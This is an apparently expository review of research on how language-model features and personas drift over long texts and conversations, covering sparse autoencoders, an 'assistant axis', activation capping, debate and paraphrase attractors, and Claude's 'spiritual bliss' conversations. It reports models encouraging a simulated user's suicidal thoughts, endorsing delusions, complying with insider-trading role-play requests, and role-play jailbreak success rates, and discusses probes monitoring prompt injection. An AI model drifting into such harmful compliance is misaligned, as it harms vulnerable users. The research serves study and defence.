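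In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) note that features for broad concepts commonly activate at scattered positions. Other features depend on particular words. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for a feature that detects backtracking, where a writer abandons one approach and tries another. After they removed cue words such as "wait" from the test passages, the token-level features detected fewer than 5% of the cases. A feature trained on averages over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens detected 66%.

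Der and colleagues train their autoencoder on the average vector of a whole conversation turn, which removes detail that differs between tokens. In one example, this autoencoder had an active feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the token-level one indicated only that the text was about numbers. But the turn-level autoencoder gives one set of features per turn, so it cannot show when a switch happens within a turn.

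A running average smooths out flicker but can make a feature seem active after it has stopped. With λ = 0.95, the scattered activations above become a steady level of about 0.2. A single accidental activation also leaves a trace, which takes 13.5 tokens to halve. If one topic replaces another in a single step, the old feature remains stronger than the new one for 13 tokens, so the abrupt switch looks gradual.

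Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the slow states are smooth partly by construction, and measured the effect. Their score takes a feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's vector, so lower values are smoother. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Features | All | Slow or high-level | Fast or low-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.14 | – | – |
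| Temporal | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Persistent, running state | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Persistent, before averaging | – | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Before averaging, the slow features are the least smooth in the table. The Temporal version's result may also be fragile. On Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues found its high-level features smoother than its low-level ones (0.09 against 0.17), but Luo and colleagues found the reverse (0.18 against 0.11).

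Smoothing can create apparent blocks of similar states. Luo and colleagues joined sentences from four subjects and compared the slow states of every pair of tokens. The average similarity was 0.57 higher within sentences than between them, which they take as a sign that the state follows the subject. Before smoothing, the gap was 0.03. But smoothing pure noise would also produce a gap, because tokens in the same sentence are closer together. With λ = 0.9 and four sentences of 25 tokens each, the expected similarity is about 0.47 within sentences and 0.07 between them, so some of the measured gap requires no information about the subject.

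### A switch at a known position

To get a baseline for this effect, a researcher could record the vectors from natural text, shuffle them and run the trained autoencoder on the result. Any persistence that remains would come from the method. Luo and colleagues, working with standard features, instead shuffled the sentences before the language model read them, which measures how much of the persistence depends on the continuity of the text.

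A researcher can separate the method's memory from the model's by switching texts at a known position. The researcher appends text B to text A and, in a second run, to an unrelated text C. As in the replay test, any difference between the two runs after the join must come from the earlier text. For a Persistent Sparse Autoencoder, the researcher repeats the comparison with the running state reset to zero at the join. If the difference disappears, it came only from the autoencoder's average. If it remains, the language model's own vectors still carry information about the earlier text.

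In plots by Bhalla and colleagues, some features stayed active after the join between two texts, although the second text was unrelated to them. The researchers suggest that the model was retaining earlier context. Their encoder has no running state, so it cannot have carried the activity over. But the features might also have been responding to something in the second text that their labels do not mention. Running the model on the second text alone would distinguish between these explanations.

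Luo and colleagues came close to the full design. They followed a passage with a new document on the same subject or a different one, and found that groups of related features were more active for up to 256 tokens when the subject continued. But the two new documents contained different words, so the features may have responded only to those words. Wang and colleagues measure persistence as the chance that a feature is active in two neighbouring passages, minus the chance for passages from different documents. Since the language model processes each passage separately, this measure can only reflect content that the passages share.

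The distinction matters when researchers use slow features as monitors. Luo and colleagues replayed logs from AI agents through Gemma-2-2B. Some of the logs contained a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent reads. They trained a probe at the end of the untrusted passage and applied it up to 350 tokens later. The probe's accuracy fell towards chance with fast and standard features, while slow features kept a clearer signal. Over 350 tokens, a feature with λ = 0.918 would retain less than a trillionth of its state, and even one with λ = 0.993 would retain less than a tenth. Luo and colleagues suggest that the same features also activate again later. The injected text also remains in the context, which may be enough to sustain the signal.

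### When the same feature means something else

All these plots depend on a feature meaning the same thing at token 5,000 as at token 50. But Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a direction that marks true answers at the start of a conversation can mark false ones later. A flat line on a feature plot could therefore hide a change of state, and a sudden jump could occur because the model has started using the direction differently. Labelling each feature twice, once from examples early in long texts and once from late ones, would reveal some of these changes in meaning.

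A feature can also disappear from the plot while its meaning and strength stay the same. If the number of active features is fixed and the text introduces more concepts, stronger features can displace a weaker one. Measuring the model's vector directly along the feature's direction, as Luo and colleagues did in their persistence test, shows whether the feature has weakened or has only been displaced.

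## Drift and recurring endpoints in long conversations

A language model trained as a chat assistant can begin a conversation sounding like a careful professional and end it sounding like a mystic. If the model has moved to another stable state, it should stay there even when the user goes back to ordinary requests, whereas a model that has only followed the user's messages should return to its earlier behavior. Researchers have investigated which of these happens by measuring activations at each turn and by comparing the texts in which conversations end.

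### An axis built from characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, worked with three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote instructions for 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and an oracle. Each model answered 240 questions in each character under five versions of the instructions, giving 1,200 answers per character. A second model judged whether the answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the residual-stream vectors over the tokens of those that were. They did the same for answers the model gave as its usual self. The axis is a difference between averages:

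v = (average for the usual assistant) − (average for all fully played characters).

The position of a turn is the projection of its average vector onto v, and a high value means the reply resembles the usual assistant. Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the characters differ most, and found one with bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. Its cosine similarity to v was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model, which supports the choice of v. When they pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models more often claimed a human name or a life history, and strong pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

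A low position on the axis shows that a reply is unlike the assistant, but not which character it resembles instead. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. Together, all the directions that distinguish characters account for only 19 to 34% of the variation in ordinary replies, so two conversations at the same position can be in very different states. The axis is also built from answers to single questions, and Lampinen and colleagues found that directions can change their meaning during a conversation. It would be worth rebuilding the axis from late turns to see whether it still points the same way.

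### Fifteen turns with a simulated user

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had a stronger model (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5) play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Five user profiles with 20 topics each gave 100 conversations of each kind, and each conversation ran for up to 15 turns.

In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the assistant's usual range. In therapy and philosophy conversations, they drifted much further. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users.

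These results are averages over conversations at each turn, so a gradual decline could come from sudden jumps in individual conversations. If every conversation jumped once from the assistant end to the other, at a random turn between 2 and 15, the average would still fall in a straight line. The individual conversations that Lu and colleagues plot look more like gradual changes. In one, Llama's position fell slowly as a distressed simulated user grew attached to the model, which eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. But they plot only a few conversations, and each point is an average over a whole reply, which would hide a jump within it.

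### How much the latest message explains

Lu and colleagues then converted each user message into a vector representing its meaning and used the vector to predict the position of the model's next reply. The vectors explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on its previous position.

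That is plausible, but the regression is a weak test of it. The 15,000 messages must come from all four kinds of conversation, since each kind could supply at most 4,500. A message would therefore predict much of the position just by showing whether the conversation is about code or grief.

The 10% figure is also hard to interpret. Suppose the model has no memory, the message explains 65% of the variation in position, and the part it explains has a correlation of 0.55 from one turn to the next. The message would then explain about 10% of the variation in movement, as in the experiment. A model that carried 30% of its previous position forward could give the same two figures if successive messages were a little more alike. Adding the previous position to the regression would help distinguish these cases.

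In one case study, the first message told Qwen to play an information broker who facilitates insider trading, and Qwen's position dropped. It fell further when the user asked about the character's background and rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After several explanations, the position was back in the assistant's range. Qwen had consistently complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one, for help with a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs.

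Lu and colleagues see an "Assistant attractor" here. But the requests for explanations also pushed the model towards the assistant end, so its return may only reflect the new input. The return took several requests, which suggests that earlier turns still had some influence. The conversation text can explain that influence, because it still included the instruction to play the broker. There is no sign of a second stable state, in which the model would have stayed a broker however many ordinary questions followed. Drift in these conversations looks mainly like a gradual change that follows the user's messages, with some lag.

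The simulated user complicates this because it responds to the model. A slightly odd reply from the model can prompt a more personal message from the user, which can prompt an odder reply. This feedback could sustain the drift even if the model alone would not.

### A floor under the projection

Lu and colleagues also prevented the drift, using a method they call activation capping. At selected layers they replaced each vector h by

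h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v and brings it up to 5. A projection of 7 stays as it is.

They set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their original collection of answers, and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The cap reduced harmful responses to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Without the cap, these jailbreaks worked 65 to 89% of the time across the three models.

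The researchers also replayed conversations that had gone wrong, sending the same user messages with the cap on. The capped models encouraged isolated users to seek contact with other people, and no longer endorsed one user's delusions about having awakened the AI. Position on the axis therefore contributes to the harmful behaviour. But these replays don't show where the model would settle without the cap, because the cap changes the update map and makes low positions impossible.

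Removing the cap halfway through such a replay would be more informative. If the projection then fell to where it was in the original conversation, the user's messages would be enough to explain the drift. If it stayed high, the model's own earlier replies would be keeping it there, and the conversation could follow either of two courses with the same user messages.

### Where debates end

When two models talk to each other, they receive no outside input after the opening instructions, so there is no changing user to account for. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 topics, including school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns, with one speaker in favour and one against. The two speakers were either the same model ("self-play") or different models ("mixed play").

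Ko and Geiping measured only the debaters' text, not their activations. A separate small model turned each reply into a vector of 384 numbers, and they subtracted the average vector for the topic. A debating model's endpoint for a topic is the vector of its final reply.

Ko and Geiping scored how separate each model's self-play endpoints were from those of the nearest other model. The score is the average squared distance between the two sets of endpoints, divided by the average squared distance of the first model's endpoints from their centre. Ko and Geiping interpret scores above 1 as a sign of separate basins, and the scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

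However, this score can never be below 1. If W_A and W_B are the spreads of the two models and D is the distance between their centres, the average squared distance between the sets is W_A + W_B + D², so

score = 1 + (W_B + D²)/W_A.

Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models score below 2. The nearest neighbour of these four is Gemini Flash, whose endpoints are close together, which makes W_B small. Based on the published figures, the centres of Nemotron and Gemini Flash are about 0.34 apart, while Nemotron's endpoints typically lie about 0.61 from their own centre.

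A second measure also suggests that different models' endpoints overlap heavily. Grouping the endpoints by model in a two-dimensional projection gave a silhouette score of only 0.066, out of a maximum of 1. The grouping was still much better than chance, so a model's identity detectably affects how its debates end.

That mark remained when both speakers were neutral discussants instead of opponents, and a different text encoder gave a broadly similar geometry. Ko and Geiping also repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, and the repeats ended in comparable regions.

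These results could arise without alternative stable states. Each model has its own weights and therefore its own update map, so the models would be expected to reach different endpoints even if each had a single stable way of debating, or just a recognisable writing style. The repeated runs point to one endpoint per model rather than several, although three runs could easily miss a rarer one.

It is also unclear whether the debates had settled by turn 20. Across all conversations, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, and Ko and Geiping do not report whether the vectors had stopped moving. A model's debates on different topics generally did not converge either. In five of the eight models, the endpoints were more spread out across topics than the first turns. Part of that increase may come from the starting point, since six models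 have exactly the same spread at the first turn, which suggests that this turn is a shared opening text.

### The pull between two models

In mixed play, Ko and Geiping asked how far each speaker moved towards its partner's usual endpoint. Let s_A and s_B be the self-play endpoints of models A and B on one topic, and m_A the endpoint of A after debating B. The pull on A is

α = (m_A − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖².

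The score is 0 if A does not move towards B's endpoint and 1 if it moves all the way. Claude Haiku had the lowest average, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67. The two speakers' endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than in self-play.

Random variation can produce a positive α even if the models have no influence on each other. Suppose A's self-play debate happened to end to the left of A's usual endpoint. A new run of A will probably end further to the right, and B's endpoint will often be to the right as well, so A will appear to have moved towards B. If A and B had the same average endpoint and equally large random variation, α would average about 0.5 with no influence at all. Replacing the mixed run with a second self-play run would provide the missing baseline. Ko and Geiping built a similar baseline only for movement at right angles to the line between the two endpoints.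 This sideways movement averaged 0.82 of the line's length, compared with 0.75 for the baseline, so most of it can be explained without interaction.

Closer endpoints are also ambiguous. Two speakers in the same debate answer the same arguments, while the two self-play endpoints come from separate debates. That difference alone could make the speakers' endpoints closer together than the self-play endpoints.

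Some of the uneven influence is still probably real. Noise would make models with more scattered endpoints look more movable, but Claude Haiku's endpoints are more scattered than Gemini Flash's, and its α is only half as large. The replies also suggest this. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners did so more when debating it than in self-play.

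In the mixed debates, averaging the endpoints over topics before comparing them distorted the results. It raised the apparent gain in closeness from 23.6% to 44.0% and changed which model had the stronger pull in 7 of 17 pairings. Ko and Geiping therefore compare endpoints topic by topic in their main results.

### Paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues avoided the problem of a growing transcript by showing the model only its latest output. The model paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. Because the instruction stayed the same and the current text was the whole state, this is one of the few language-model experiments that fit the textbook definition of a dynamical system, apart from the randomness of sampling.

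The texts soon began to alternate between two versions. In one example, GPT-4o mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", then that it "acts as a protection", then that it "serves as a safeguard" again. Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier. The score was 1 minus the average edit distance, so identical texts would score 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't establish a cycle. They also compared all pairs of rounds and found that even-numbered versions resembled one another, as did odd-numbered ones.

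The two versions together form a single attractor, like the alternation between +0.96 and −0.96 in the map tanh(−2x). They are not alternative stable states, because neither lasts longer than one round.

The task may explain the cycle. A paraphrase must express the same meaning in new words, and the version before the current one always meets that requirement. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model that earlier version and required a text different from both, the cycle lengthened to three rounds. The two-round cycle persisted when they switched at random among four prompts or alternated among four models. It also appeared in other tasks that can be undone, such as translating back and forth. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) similarly reports that the same model can converge, oscillate or wander depending on the instruction in the loop.

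The way Wang and colleagues chose each paraphrase strengthened the cycle. In every round, the model produced ten candidates and they kept the most probable one, which removes much of the randomness. The cycle weakened when they picked a candidate at random instead.

They altered 5% of the text after every round to see whether the cycle resists disturbance. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words to 0.62. They attribute the small effect of synonyms to a strong pull towards the cycle. But the score would also be high if an edit moved the text into a new cycle and it stayed there, so a high score doesn't show that the text returned to the old one.

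Whether cycles coexist depends on which cycles count as different. Two sentences about different subjects end in different cycles under the same instruction, but only because paraphrasing preserves their meaning. An edit that changed the meaning would presumably persist, as a push along a line attractor does. A better test would start from several wordings of one sentence, since two distinct cycles with the same meaning would be alternative stable states in a more interesting sense.

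### One push to a loop of text

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* tested the effects of inserting a single passage while GPT-4o mini repeatedly continued its own text for 30 steps. The passage was written to fit in with the text and inserted at a chosen step. Each run with an insertion was paired with a matching run without one, and the final texts were sorted into clusters.

Two undisturbed twin runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, because the model samples its words at random. One prompt may therefore have several possible outcomes, or the clusters may be arbitrary divisions of a continuous range. Inserting about 40 tokens raised the rate of disagreement to 50%. Without the undisturbed twins for comparison, the insertion would seem to have changed the outcome in half of the runs, although it added only about 15 percentage points.

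Whether the change lasted depended strongly on how much earlier text stayed in the model's input. One version of the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, and another kept the full history. After a 400-token insertion, about 36% of the runs with limited history had left their original cluster and were still outside it at the end. With the full history, the share was about 50%, and it rose to 75 to 80% with 1,500-token insertions. The limited history had usually dropped the inserted passage by the end, so much of the lasting effect came from text that was still in the input. Runs that stayed away after the passage was dropped are better candidates for a second stable state, but some would have changed cluster without the insertion.

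Thirty steps were also too few to show the long-run behaviour. At the largest doses, fewer runs seemed to stay in the cluster they had first moved to, but 73% of this dip disappeared when the experiment continued for another 50 steps.

### From spiritual bliss to circular goodbyes

The best-known candidate for a conversational attractor appeared when Anthropic had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes these conversations, which began with prompts as open as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of them, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then moved on to effusive gratitude. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported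 that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

Later accounts have confused these figures. Ko and Geiping write that more than 90% of the conversations converged on the final, symbolic phase, but in the system card that percentage refers to the early turn to the topic of consciousness. The card gives no percentage for the ending, only "most".

Averages are again a poor guide to single conversations. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, or about 3,000 times in total. One conversation contained 2,725 of them, and more than four-fifths contained none.

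The strongest sign of attraction is that conversations with other beginnings reached the same ending. In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific role or a task, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of interactions entered the bliss state within 50 turns. When the copies could end their conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase. The pattern thus depended on a rule that made them keep talking when they had nothing left to do.

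Ko and Geiping mention one proposed explanation, in which each copy returns a slightly intensified version of the other's positive tone. This amplification would move a conversation away from its starting point, but something else must stop the drift. In the map tanh(2x), growth stops because the curve flattens. Strings of emoji and empty messages could have a similar effect in a conversation, since they leave little to intensify.

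Later models end their conversations differently. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models, which began with variously worded permission to act freely:

| Model | Reported ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
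| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The bliss ending no longer occurred from the 4.5 generation onwards. Consciousness was the main subject of 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but of fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Claude Mythos Preview's. As with the debates, these are differences between update maps and do not show one system switching between states.

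About 43% of Claude Opus 4.6's conversations did not end in single emoji, although all began with much the same instruction. This is the closest these studies come to showing several endpoints in one model under one input. But the wording of the instruction varied, which could account for some of the difference, and a conversation classified by its state at turn 30 might have changed by turn 60. A stricter test would start many conversations from one identical prompt, select those that reached different endings, interrupt each with the same few ordinary messages, and let them continue. If each returned to its own ending, the model would have passed the tests of return and coexistence.
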